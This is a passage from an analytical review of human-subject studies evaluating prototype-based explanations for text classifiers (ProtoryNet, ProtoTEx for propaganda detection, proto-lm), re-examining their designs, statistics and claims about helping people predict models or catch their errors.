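Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the before-and-after comparison to test explanations of question-answering models. They also tested whether one model's step-by-step reasoning helped predict other models' answers. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the questions. Prototypes could help in the same way, by reminding people what a mildly positive review looks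 like. Researchers could measure how much of the gain is specific to the classifier by also showing people prototypes from a different one.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) reused Hase and Bansal's human results. They trained programs to predict a classifier's output from an input and its explanation, then compared the programs' accuracy with people's. They included LIME and Anchor but left out the prototype, Decision Boundary and Composite methods, which they call "bespoke", because none had outperformed the standard methods.

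That reason comes from the income records, where prototypes gained 1.7 points, LIME 11.3 and Anchor 5.0. On movie reviews, prototypes gained the most, at 3.7 points, followed by Anchor at 1.7 and LIME at 1.0, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also present the income figures as results of the forward test, but Hase and Bansal state in their conference slides that the LIME figure covers both the forward and counterfactual tests.

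The programs also saw each test item together with its own explanation, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately avoided. With LIME, the programs reached 94% accuracy after 16 training examples and 100% after 100, while people averaged 82%. Some of that gap may arise because LIME's weights point towards the prediction and so leak the answer.

In a review of 70 papers on interpretability, Hase and Shen called for "more systematic evaluations" of explanations based on examples and prototypes. The later experiments described here that reused the before-and-after design did not include prototypes, so the 9.5-point gain still rests on the original 192 responses.

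## The ProtoryNet survey on matching prototypes and finding the cause of errors

Hong, Wang and Baek (2023), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories*, showed people a classifier's wrong predictions and asked them which prototype was responsible. The paper is the final version of the one that introduced ProtoryNet in 2020, and its main survey compares ProtoryNet with ProSeNet on Yelp reviews.

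### One prototype for each sentence

ProSeNet compares a whole review with other whole reviews. ProtoryNet splits the review into sentences, and a large pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The similarity between a sentence and a prototype is

s = exp(−d / 10)

where d is the straight-line distance between the two points. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.90, and a distance of 2 gives 0.82.

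For each sentence, ProtoryNet keeps the similarity to the closest prototype and sets the others to zero. Suppose there are three prototypes, and the similarities for a two-sentence review are (0.90, 0.82, 0.74) and (0.70, 0.75, 0.88). The network passes on (0.90, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.88). The position of the remaining number identifies the matched prototype, and its size shows how close the match is. Discarding the other similarities lowers accuracy on Yelp reviews only from 95.6% to 95.4%.

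An LSTM then processes the rows in order, one sentence at a time, and a few more layers turn its final state into a score between 0 and 1, where higher means a more positive review. Because the state depends on the order of the rows, the same prototypes in a different order can produce a different label.

To make the sequence readable, Hong and colleagues give each prototype a sentiment score by feeding it back into the trained network as if it were a complete review. "I love this place" scores 0.972 and "Food was terrible" scores 0.011. The explanation lists each sentence's prototype with its score, and a small graph shows the scores rising and falling. The researchers call this sequence a prototype trajectory.

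The LSTM receives the similarities and their positions but not the sentiment scores, which the researchers calculate afterwards for the reader. The graph therefore summarizes how the network treats each prototype on its own, which may differ from how it treats the same prototype in the middle of a review.

ProtoryNet classified 96.2% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.2% for ProSeNet and 96.7% for DistilBERT, a language model without prototypes. The researchers cut ProtoryNet's prototypes from 200 to 15 on this dataset without losing accuracy.

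### The tasks and the results

The survey had 111 participants. The researchers recruited 42 of them, who described themselves as non-technical, on Mechanical Turk. The other 69 came from the researchers' home institution and had at least a master's degree and advanced knowledge of recurrent networks, which include LSTMs.

The first task was a version of the ProSeNet matching test, with ten questions for each model. In the printed example, participants had to find the sentence closest in "sentimental semantics" to "It was delicious". The options were "They are great", a sentence from someone who never went back, "Great location but low on amenities", and none of these. The first option doesn't mention food, but it is the only one that is positive throughout, so participants could answer by sentiment alone, and the question's wording encouraged this. Participants also rated how easy it was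 to choose, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy).

For the error diagnosis task, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two models and gave them a short lesson on how it worked. Each person then diagnosed three wrong predictions and could answer "I can't decide" for any of them.

Hong and colleagues compared the average scores for the two models with t-tests, separately for each group.

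| Measure | Technical users | Non-technical users |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's match | Significantly higher for ProtoryNet | Significantly higher for ProtoryNet |
| Ease of choosing a match | Easier for ProtoryNet, with stronger evidence | Easier for ProtoryNet, with weaker evidence |
| Correct diagnosis of errors | Significantly higher for ProtoryNet | Higher for ProtoryNet, but not significantly |

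The matching result is the best supported because it holds in both groups. The result on finding the cause of errors is less certain, but it matters most for people who want to use these explanations to catch mistakes.

### Technical and non-technical users

It would be natural to conclude that ProtoryNet helps experts diagnose errors but does not help other people. The tests don't establish this. With random assignment, about 21 non-technical people saw each model and gave 63 diagnoses between them. If about half of the answers were right and all were independent, the standard error of the difference between the models would be

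√(0.25 / 63 + 0.25 / 63) ≈ 0.089

or 9 percentage points. A true advantage of 15 points would then reach significance only 39% of the time. The technical group was larger, so the same advantage would reach significance there about 58% of the time. The different verdicts could therefore come from the group sizes alone. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this inference too: to show that an effect differs between two groups, researchers have to compare the effects directly.

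Technical and non-technical users did not differ significantly in the matching task, which Hong and colleagues take to suggest that non-technical users understand prototypes equally well. But as with Hase and Bansal's ratings, a nonsignificant result does not rule out a real difference. The diagnosis scores also offer little support for equal understanding. The two groups did about equally well with ProSeNet, but only the technical users clearly did better with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet. This is roughly what we would expect if technical knowledge helps people diagnose ProtoryNet's errors.

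Even a clear difference between the groups would have been hard to interpret, because one group consisted of highly educated people at the researchers' own institution and the other of paid workers on a website. The groups probably also differed in motivation, time spent on each question, and knowledge of recurrent networks. Some of the technical users may have known the researchers, which could have led them to rate the new model more generously for ease.

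As in the ProSeNet study, more participants would not have made up for the small number of questions. Each model's diagnosis score is based on three mistakes, so one unusually easy or confusing question can change it a lot.

### Short sentences against whole reviews

Hong and colleagues attribute ProtoryNet's advantage to sentences being easier to compare than whole reviews, and they designed the network around this. Shorter prototypes are a real benefit to someone choosing between the two systems as they stand.

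The survey therefore provides little evidence about trajectories, because participants could match sentences and find them easy to match without considering their order. ProtoryNet also uses a large pretrained sentence encoder, while the ProSeNet used for comparison has a much smaller LSTM. Some of the agreement between people and ProtoryNet may be due to the encoder, which already placed sentences with similar meanings near each other before prototypes were added.

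The comparison also tested ProSeNet on longer reviews than Ming and colleagues had used, and without shortening the prototypes as they had. In the printed diagnosis question, the three ProSeNet prototypes are 50, 29 and 32 words long, while the three ProtoryNet prototypes total 26 words. Long reviews are a fair test because most Yelp reviews are long, but participants could do worse with ProSeNet simply because they had to read about four times as much prototype text.

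Testing a network with sentence prototypes and ProSeNet's weighted sum would have helped to separate these explanations. If people had diagnosed its errors as well as they diagnosed ProtoryNet's, the advantage could have been attributed to the short prototypes, not the trajectory.

It is also unclear which version of ProtoryNet the 111 participants judged. None of the prototypes in the printed matching and diagnosis questions is among the 15 that the final paper lists for Yelp. The participants presumably saw an earlier network or one with more prototypes, so their scores may not apply to the 15-prototype version.

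### One angry review with two explanations

The printed diagnosis questions use the same review for both models. In it, a customer warns others not to go, reports new problems with a car after paying $800, and ends with "Unbelievable!" Both models labeled the review positive.

ProtoryNet's explanation has one row for each sentence.

| Sentence | Matched prototype | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
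| "Don't go." | "Definitely won't be going back to this location" | 0.005 |
| More car trouble after an $800 bill | The business must get more complaint letters than it can handle | 0.198 |
| "Unbelievable!" | "but eh" | 0.683 |

The expected answer is presumably the third prototype. The first two matches are sensible, and the third has the only score above 0.5. A participant could find it by looking for the highest number, without reading any of the sentences.

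But the third prototype can't explain the mistake by itself. The three scores average 0.295, which is clearly negative. To reach a positive label, the LSTM must have given the last sentence extra weight, responded to the rise from 0.005 to 0.683, or done something else that the display does not show. The score of 0.683 is also odd for a shrug like "but eh". The encoder, the score and the LSTM may all have contributed to the error, but respondents could express any of this only by choosing prototype 3 or "I can't decide".

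ProSeNet's explanation has three whole reviews, each with a similarity and a weight for one class. The last column below applies the rule from the lesson, subtracting support for the negative class.

| Prototype | Similarity | Class and weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 24-hour grocery store with great service and good deli food | 0.732 | Positive, 0.784 | +0.574 |
| A tiny Starbucks with little seating and friendly staff | 0.718 | Negative, 0.445 | −0.320 |
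| Fried chicken that exceeded the customer's expectations | 0.715 | Negative, 0.751 | −0.537 |
| Sum | | | −0.283 |

The sum is negative, so by this rule ProSeNet should have labeled the review correctly. Ming and colleagues' own formula gives the same result, with a 43% probability of a positive label based on scores of 0.57 for the positive class and 0.86 for the negative class. The three prototypes on the screen therefore cannot account for the prediction that participants had to explain.

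Prototypes missing from the display may have made the total positive. The three similarities shown are almost equal, so the next few prototypes may have been nearly as close. A fourth prototype with a similarity of 0.71 and a positive weight of 0.5 would add 0.355 and bring the total to +0.07. If so, participants looking for the cause of the error saw only part of it.

The grocery store review is still the most likely intended answer, because it is the only one that counts towards the positive class. Whether it caused the error depends on the missing prototypes, which must have added more than 0.28 in total to make the prediction positive. Removing the grocery store review would have corrected the label only if the missing prototypes added less than 0.86.

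The other possibility is a misprint, since the fried chicken review is full of praise but supports the negative class. If its label should be "positive", the sum becomes +0.79, which fits the prediction. But then the grocery store and fried chicken prototypes contribute almost equally, and removing either one would still leave a total above +0.2. No single prototype would have caused the error, although respondents were asked to name one.

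The lesson may have added to the confusion. Its worked example for ProSeNet contained only positive prototypes, so participants never saw how to handle a negative one. Someone who followed the example and added all three products would get +1.43 and think the explanation made sense. Someone who ignored the numbers and looked for the worst match might choose the fried chicken prototype, since a happy diner has little in common with an angry car owner, even though that prototype pushed the model towards the correct label according to the printed figures.

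The question with no defensible answer was one of only three about ProSeNet. If everyone missed it, the average score could not exceed 67%. Some of ProSeNet's disadvantage in the comparison may therefore come from that question.

### Who decides what caused the error

Hong and colleagues report that the participants' consensus matched the researchers' own answers. This shows that the answers were not eccentric, but the researchers and participants were looking at the same display. If the display leaves out part of the cause, they can all agree on the wrong explanation.

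The researchers could have tested what caused the error in the car review by changing the LSTM's input and running it again. They could have replaced the row for "but eh" with the row for a plainly negative prototype. If the label had changed to negative, the match would have been a cause of the error. They could also have kept all three matches and moved "Unbelievable!" to the beginning. A change of label would then have shown that the order mattered too. Deleting a prototype from ProtoryNet is less informative, because the model then matches the sentence to its next nearest prototype, which may be just as misleading.

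A poor match does not always lead to a wrong prediction. In another review from the paper, a customer wrote that a restaurant was "pricey but well worth it". ProtoryNet matched this to a complaint from someone who would rather spend that kind of money where the service is good, with a sentiment score of 0.028. Most readers would call that a poor match, but the model correctly labeled the review positive.

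In the other case, the matches are reasonable but the prediction is wrong. A customer found the shrimp boil badly under-seasoned but liked the service and atmosphere. ProtoryNet matched the first sentence to a complaint about overcooked burgers and the second to "I love this place". The model predicted positive, but the true label was negative. Hong and colleagues trace this error to the LSTM, which treats a complaint followed by praise as a positive pattern, so neither prototype would have been a good answer to a diagnosis question.

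### The part of the decision that people cannot see

The researchers tested how much the LSTM matters by replacing it with simpler methods that used the sentiment scores. Averaging the scores gave 80.2% accuracy on Yelp. Logistic regression, which gives each position in the review its own weight, reached 82.5%, and a decision tree reached 92.3%. With the LSTM, accuracy was 96.2%.

The 16-point gap between the average and the LSTM means they disagree on at least 16% of reviews. A person who judges from the graph whether the scores are mostly high or mostly low would therefore often predict the wrong output. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the average was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 88.1% for ProtoryNet.

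Hong and colleagues conclude that the order of the sentences matters. That is plausible, but the methods also differed in the information they had. The simpler methods got only the sentiment scores, while the LSTM had information about which prototype each sentence matched. A decision tree given only scores can't distinguish two prototypes with the same score, even if one is about food and the other about service. This lost information may explain some of the gap.

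The researchers could not do without the LSTM, so they explained it with a second program that produces an automaton, a kind of flowchart that follows the sequence of prototypes and ends in a label. The automaton for positive Yelp reviews agreed with the LSTM 91.4% of the time. In the paper's introduction, the researchers criticize explanations of this type for only approximating the real decision. ProtoryNet avoids that problem when it matches sentences to prototypes, but the automaton only approximates how the LSTM turns those prototypes into a label.

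The researchers also offer a rule of thumb based on the automata: a review is generally positive if it reaches a prototype with a high score, and negative if its first sentence matches one with a low score. The shrimp and car reviews break the second half of the rule, because both open with a low-scoring match but got a positive label. Another review breaks the first half. It begins with "I used to LOVE this place", which matches the highest-scoring prototype, but the model correctly labeled it negative.

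In a second survey, which appears in the final paper, participants read a review and chose the correct trajectory (the whole sequence of prototypes) from four options. The researchers kept responses from 37 people, each randomly assigned to a network with 15 prototypes or one with 100. Each person answered four questions, and the average accuracy was around 60%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

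Accuracy was lower than in the matching task, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the need to understand several prototypes at once. This is plausible because each of the four reviews had four sentences, and a person who matched each sentence correctly 88% of the time would match all four in a review correctly 60% of the time.

However, participants only chose the sequence of prototypes and did not predict the label, so the task did not cover the LSTM. Someone could pick the right sequence for the shrimp review, a complaint followed by "I love this place", without knowing that the model would classify it as positive.

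## The ProtoTEx studies on recognizing propaganda and predicting the model

Propaganda is harder to recognize than the sentiment of a restaurant review. Almost anyone can tell whether a reviewer liked a meal, so people who judged explanations of review classifiers needed little help with the reviews themselves. Das and colleagues tested whether prototype explanations help non-experts recognize propaganda in news sentences, and separately whether the explanations help people predict the classifier's output.

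### Why propaganda is hard to recognize

The sentences come from a dataset that Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) presented in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*. They collected 451 articles, 372 of them from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check classifies as propagandistic. Professional annotators marked every passage that used one of 18 propaganda techniques. The most common is loaded language, or words with strong emotional implications, such as "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting." Others include name calling, exaggeration and appeals to fear. ProtoTEx performs sentence-level detection, in which a sentence counts as propaganda if it contains at least one marked passage.

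Many of these passages look like ordinary writing. The annotators' instructions illustrate the technique called doubt with the question "Is he ready to be the Mayor?", which an undecided voter might also ask. Even the professionals, who worked in two pairs, often disagreed. Before they discussed their answers, agreement within each pair was only 0.30 and 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Usually one annotator had missed a passage that the other had marked. After discussion, the teams kept 5,921 passages that only one annotator had spotted, equal to almost four-fifths of the final total of 7,485.

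Da San Martino and colleagues chose not to use untrained online workers, partly because learning the 18 propaganda techniques takes a long time. In preliminary tests, they also found that people were unlikely to recognize propaganda that expressed their own beliefs. Das and colleagues recruited online workers anyway, to find out whether explanations help non-experts. The workers' political beliefs may explain some of the answers that differed from the true labels.

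Das and colleagues write that 35.2% of the dataset's 21,230 sentences contain propaganda, but the true share is lower. Da San Martino and colleagues got this figure by dividing the number of marked passages by the number of sentences, and one sentence can contain several passages. They also report that a program that labels every test sentence as propaganda is right 23.9% of the time, which is therefore the share of test sentences that contain propaganda. *Cost-Sensitive BERT for Generalisable Sentence Classification with Imbalanced Data* (2020) reports a share of 28% (4,720 of 16,965 sentences) for the training set of a slightly larger version of the dataset.

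### Nineteen prototypes for propaganda and one for its absence

ProtoTEx uses the large version of BART as its encoder and has 20 prototypes. It computes the squared distance from each sentence to every prototype, then rescales the distances, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, distances of 1, 4 and 7 to three prototypes would become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. As in ProSeNet, each class's score is a weighted sum, but ProtoTEx applies the weights to the rescaled distances. A close match has a negative rescaled distance, so a propaganda prototype needs a negative weight for closeness to it to count in favor of propaganda.

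Classifiers of this kind often add a constant, called a bias, to each class's score, which can favor one class regardless of the sentence. Das and colleagues set the bias to zero so that all the information has to pass through the prototypes, and they describe the resulting explanations as faithful by design.

Nineteen prototypes represent propaganda, and one, the negative prototype, represents its absence. Sentences without propaganda may have nothing in common except that they lack propaganda techniques, so the negative prototype gives the model a single reference point for all of them. During training, the program alternates between moving the prototypes closer to the training sentences and adjusting the encoder and the weights to bring the sentences closer to the prototypes. It handles the two classes separately so that the sentences without propaganda form their own cluster.

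The rescaling makes the explanations more varied. When Das and colleagues looked up the five training sentences nearest to each prototype, they found 88 different sentences out of a possible 100. Without rescaling they found only 17, so users would have seen much the same examples whichever prototypes were involved.

The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that really are propaganda with the share of propaganda sentences that the model flags. ProtoTEx scored 0.64 for the propaganda class and 0.85 for the other class. The average of the two, called macro-F1, was 0.75, the same as for BART without prototypes. In a 2019 competition on the same task, the best of 25 teams scored 0.63 for the propaganda class, according to *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019).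 The competition had its own test set, so that score is only roughly comparable with ProtoTEx's.

The two F1 scores also reveal the model's ordinary accuracy. If E is the share of sentences that the model gets wrong, the definition of F1 implies that it correctly flags 0.89E and correctly clears 2.83E. These three shares must add up to 1, so

E = 1 / (1 + 0.89 + 2.83) ≈ 0.21

and the model is right about 79% of the time. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 76% of the time, because most sentences contain no propaganda.

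### Twenty sentences and their examples

Das and colleagues chose 20 test sentences for both user studies. The model had correctly labeled five as propaganda and five as free of it, wrongly flagged five, and missed the propaganda in five. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States gave 540 responses in total. The researchers told the workers that the model was wrong half the time so that they wouldn't trust it too much, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

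The researchers explained a prediction by showing the training sentence nearest to each of the five prototypes that had influenced it most. A prototype's nearest training sentence never changes, so every explanation drew on the same pool of at most 20 examples. Workers who judged several sentences would have seen some of these examples repeatedly.

Only one prototype represents the absence of propaganda, so at least four of the five examples always stood for propaganda prototypes, even when the model had predicted that a sentence contained none. This makes negative predictions hard to explain, because a worker would have to infer that the model had found no propaganda in a sentence after seeing it next to four or five examples of propaganda.

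The workers received definitions and examples of four techniques: loaded language, doubt, exaggeration or minimization, and appeal to authority. Together these account for 51% of the marked passages in the dataset, but they don't include name calling, the second most common technique, which could easily appear in the explanations. In the paper's printed example, the model correctly flags a sentence about a "feeding frenzy" of internet sleuths looking for incidents involving Senator Al Franken. Two of the three similar training sentences shown are cases of name calling, one mentioning a "witch hunt" and the other a "Muslim spy ring". A worker with only the four definitions might not have known what these examples were meant to illustrate.

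### How well people recognized propaganda

In the first study, workers said whether each sentence contained propaganda. They could answer "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" or "I have no idea". Someone who picked one of the five options at random would be right 40% of the time.

Workers who saw only the sentence were right 59% of the time, while those who also saw five randomly chosen training sentences were right 44% of the time. The irrelevant examples seem to have made the task harder, perhaps because people tried to find a connection or gave up and chose "I have no idea". Random examples are therefore a weak baseline, because an explanation could beat them and still leave people less accurate than they would be with no explanation.

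The remaining workers saw the prototype examples, either alone or with the model's prediction. Das and colleagues report these workers' accuracy at four levels of model accuracy.

| Model accuracy | Prototype examples only | Examples and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 26% |
| 50% | Between 44% and 59% | Between 44% and 59% |
| 75% | No gain over 59% reported | 67% |
| 100% | Above 59% | 84% |

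There was only one model, and it labeled exactly half of the 20 sentences correctly. The researchers created the other accuracy levels afterwards by choosing which responses to count. For the 100% level they kept only responses to sentences the model had labeled correctly, and for the 0% level only responses to its errors. If they had 50 responses of each kind, they could imitate a model with 75% accuracy by keeping all 50 responses to correct predictions and a random 17 of the responses to errors.

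The 50% row therefore shows the result under the conditions the workers experienced, where the explanations made them less accurate than they were without help. The other rows estimate what would happen with a different model, assuming people would treat each prediction as they did here. That assumption is doubtful because people who knew that a model was right three times out of four would probably follow it more often, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

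### How accurate the model has to be

These results can be used to estimate how accurate the model must be before its help is worth having. With the prediction on screen, people were right 84% of the time when the model was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong. For a model with accuracy a, the expected percentage of correct answers is

84a + 26(1 − a)

This equals the unaided 59% when a = 33/58, or about 57%. Above that level, people do better with the model than alone, and below it they do worse. The formula gives 55% for the experiment as run. At a model accuracy of 75% it gives 69.5%, slightly more than the reported 67%, presumably because the researchers drew a random sample of responses for that level.

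Someone who copied every prediction would be right as often as the model, and so would break even when the model is right 59% of the time. The workers who saw the examples and the prediction broke even at almost the same model accuracy. Above that accuracy, copying gives more correct answers than the workers' approach. With a model that is right 75% of the time, copying gives 75% correct answers against the workers' 67%, and with a perfect model it gives 100% against 84%.

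The 57% is a rough estimate. If each condition in this study had about 105 responses (the likely number if the second study used 120 of the 540), the margin of error is about 21 points either way. The true margin is wider because the responses cover only 20 sentences.

The estimate also assumes that unaided people do equally well on the sentences the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Some sentences are probably hard for both people and the model. Suppose unaided people were right on 70% of the first group and 48% of the second, which still averages 59%. Then the benefit of a perfect model would be 14 points instead of 25, and the break-even accuracy would rise to 61%.

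ProtoTEx's accuracy on ordinary news sentences, about 79%, is well above either figure. The formula would then predict 72% correct answers, but on ordinary news about three-quarters of the model's correct predictions are for sentences without propaganda, compared with half in the study. Unaided people might also score higher than 59% on a set of mostly harmless sentences. To find out whether ProtoTEx helps readers in practice, the researchers would have to test them on sentences with and without propaganda in their natural proportions.

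The break-even accuracy is higher for the examples without a prediction. Das and colleagues mention an improvement at 75% only for workers who also saw the prediction. If the examples alone did not beat 59% at that level, their break-even accuracy is at least 75%, and people who saw only the examples were right at most 66% of the time when the model was right, far below the 84% for people who also saw the prediction. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the prediction. The study had no group that saw the prediction without examples, so we cannot tell whether the examples added anything.

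The researchers write in their abstract that the explanations "help non-experts to better recognize propaganda in online news." The results support this only for the simulated models with 75% and 100% accuracy, and at 75% only when people also saw the prediction. The researchers are more careful in their conclusion, where they call the evaluation a pilot and say that the explanations can improve people's performance "provided sufficient model accuracy".

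### Following the model when it is wrong

The 26% figure clearly shows over-reliance. When the model was wrong and people could see its prediction, up to 74% of them gave the same wrong answer, depending on how many chose "I have no idea". Without help, at most 41% gave a wrong answer.

In this study, the model's predictions contained no information about the true label. Of the ten sentences it labeled as propaganda, five were propaganda, and so were five of the ten it labeled as harmless. Most workers followed the predictions even though they knew the model was wrong half the time.

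A useful explanation would help people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. Assuming everyone gave a definite answer, people who saw the examples and the prediction agreed with 84% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, a gap of 10 points. On the same assumption, unaided people's judgments would have matched 59% of the correct predictions and 41% of the wrong ones, a gap of 18 points, if they were equally accurate on the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the model without helping them see when it was wrong.

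More recent experiments with other kinds of explanation have had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 74.6% of correct advice with written explanations, up from 69.9% without them, but they did not override more of the wrong advice (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that language models wrote to be more or less persuasive. These explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and did not improve average accuracy.

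Examples do not always have this effect. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to guess either someone's income level or someone's profession from an online biography. The model was wrong on 6 of the 16 cases each person saw. Examples reduced over-reliance on the model compared with explanations that highlighted words or other features, and people who saw examples did better than people alone or the model alone.

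The examples in that experiment differed from ProtoTEx's in two ways. Chen and colleagues showed the two training cases most similar to the one being judged, while ProtoTEx's examples are the ones nearest to its prototypes and may have little to do with the sentence being judged. They also gave the true label and the model's prediction for each example, so people could see when the model had misclassified a similar case and might be doing so again. Their participants were also unusual in that 73% had graduate degrees, and most had often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts.

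Other findings about examples conflict. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were better at identifying wrong predictions when they saw examples than when they saw highlighted features. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which highlighted features helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples did not. The effect of examples probably depends on which ones people see and what they learn about them.

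*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Das and colleagues used the second approach, giving people examples and a warning about errors. They could have added the first by asking people for their own answer before showing them the prediction. This would also have let them measure how often people abandoned a correct answer because the model disagreed.

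### Predicting the model's output

In the second study, workers predicted whether the model would label a sentence as propaganda. They saw the sentence with five training examples, either ProtoTEx's or random ones, and answered on the same five-option scale. They were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. The share who could not say was 8% with ProtoTEx's examples and 23.3% with random ones.

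Das and colleagues do not give the number of responses in each condition, but the percentages suggest 60, or three for each sentence. For example, 43.3% is 26 out of 60 and 23.3% is 14 out of 60. The paper also breaks down the predictions by whether the model was right, and those figures fit two groups of 30. The full results below assume these counts.

| Worker's answer | Random examples | ProtoTEx examples |
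|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction of the output | 26 | 30 |
| Incorrect prediction | 20 | 25 |
| Could not say | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The 6.7-point advantage amounts to four answers out of 60. Its margin of error is about 18 points, so a difference this large would often appear by chance. The percentages could also come from 120 responses, but the advantage would then be eight answers, which is still well within chance. The researchers would have needed about 870 responses in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

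There is better evidence that ProtoTEx's examples made people more willing to answer. Only five could not say, compared with 14 in the group shown random examples, a difference fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p is between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on the test). But correct and incorrect predictions both became more common, and the answers were no more accurate overall. Among people who gave an answer, 30 of 55 (55%) were right with ProtoTEx's examples and 26 of 46 (57%) with random ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

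Das and colleagues conclude that their explanations help people understand and predict the model. The counts support only the narrower conclusion that people who saw ProtoTEx's examples were more willing to make a prediction. They may have felt they understood the model better, or they may have found the random examples confusing.

The researchers also found that people predicted the model better when it was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%). These figures fit 17 and 13 correct predictions out of 30, so few that the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, people may have been judging the sentences for themselves. Someone who always gives their own opinion and is right 57% of the time will match 57% of the model's correct outputs and 43% of its errors.

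The counts fit this reading. When the model was wrong, four workers could not say what it would predict, and 13 chose the true label, the opposite of its output. Adding the 17 who matched its correct outputs, 30 workers gave the true label, the same number as gave the model's output. The totals therefore provide no evidence that workers were thinking about the model.

The test was also less strict than Hase and Bansal's, because people saw the explanation of the same output that they had to predict. This normally risks leaking the answer, but most of the examples here represented propaganda prototypes whatever the output was, so they revealed little about it. The exception is the training sentence that represents the negative prototype. A worker who saw it beside several sentences might have noticed that it tended to appear with harmless ones, and could then have used it to predict the output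 without understanding anything else about the model.

### A pilot study and a larger successor

Das and colleagues write that their 540 responses exceed the 70 needed for adequate statistical power, citing a handbook on eye tracking. But the number needed depends on the effect size and the number of responses per condition, and the 540 are spread across two tasks and six conditions. They are also repeated answers about the same 20 sentences. The 84% and the 26%, for instance, each come from ten sentences. A sample of this size is reasonable for a pilot, which can show whether a larger study is worth running and what it should change.

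Later researchers have mostly turned to language models that explain propaganda in words. For example, *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) presents a system that writes out its reasoning and then bases its prediction on it. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to highlight propaganda. Depending on the participant's group, it also explained the techniques, gave background information or did both. The 506 participants also included a control group and a group that read only an overview of the techniques.

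People who used the extension scored higher on a critical-thinking questionnaire than the control group, although the two groups had read different articles. The advantage disappeared once they read an article without the extension. Extension users also reported feeling more aware of propaganda, but they were not significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. The extension would have looked successful if Hoferer and colleagues had asked only how aware people felt. Das and colleagues avoided this problem in their first study by scoring every answer against the experts' labels, which also revealed the harm from wrong predictions.

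## The proto-lm comparison with word-highlighting explanations

People who saw proto-lm explanations reproduced the classifier's output about nine times out of ten, far more often than participants in the Hase and Bansal or ProtoTEx studies and slightly more often than people who saw highlighted words. But the test was much easier than the earlier ones, and the two groups seem to have answered different questions.

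### Hundreds of prototypes on top of a language model

Xie and colleagues start with a pretrained language model such as BERT, RoBERTa or BART, which produces a vector for each word of a text. An attention layer averages these vectors, giving more weight to the words that help with the task. The program compares the average with every prototype, and a final layer turns the similarities into class scores. Each class has the same number of prototypes. The final layer's starting weights are the same as in Hase and Bansal's network, so a prototype can count against a class.

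The researchers tried between 100 and 1,400 prototypes. Accuracy generally rose up to about 1,000 prototypes, then leveled off or improved only slightly. They suggest that adding prototypes stops helping once their number reaches the dimension of the language model's vectors, which is 1,024 for RoBERTa-large.

Training pulls each text towards prototypes of its own class and pushes it away from the nearest prototypes of other classes. The prototypes most similar to a text therefore tend to belong to the class the model predicts.

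### The tasks and the conditions

The user study covered two tasks. In SST-2, the model labels an excerpt from a movie review as positive or negative. In QNLI, it decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

Xie and colleagues gave three Mechanical Turk workers 50 examples from each task, under four conditions:

- the example alone
- the example with randomly chosen prototypes
- the example with the five prototypes most similar to it
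- the example with those five prototypes and the model's output

The design resembles that of the ProtoTEx studies but adds a comparison with LIME, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, three methods that highlight words. The last two trace the output back through the network to estimate how strongly each word affects it.

The table shows how often workers reproduced the model's output.

| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
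|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Five most similar prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

### A lead of four or eight judgments

Prototypes scored highest on both tasks, but they beat LIME by only 2.7 points on SST-2 and 1.7 points on QNLI. If three workers each judged 50 examples, the SST-2 lead would be 135 correct answers out of 150, against 131 for LIME.

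However, some of the percentages are impossible with 150 judgments. For example, 63 correct answers would be 42.0% and 64 would be 42.7%, so 42.3% cannot occur. All ten percentages in the table fit 300 judgments, which would make the SST-2 lead eight judgments (270 against 262). The paper does not explain where the other 150 would have come from. There may have been 100 examples, or six workers for each example.

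With 300 judgments for each method, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, and with 150 it is about 7. Neither count is enough to show that prototypes did better than LIME. The study would have needed about 2,200 judgments for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points.

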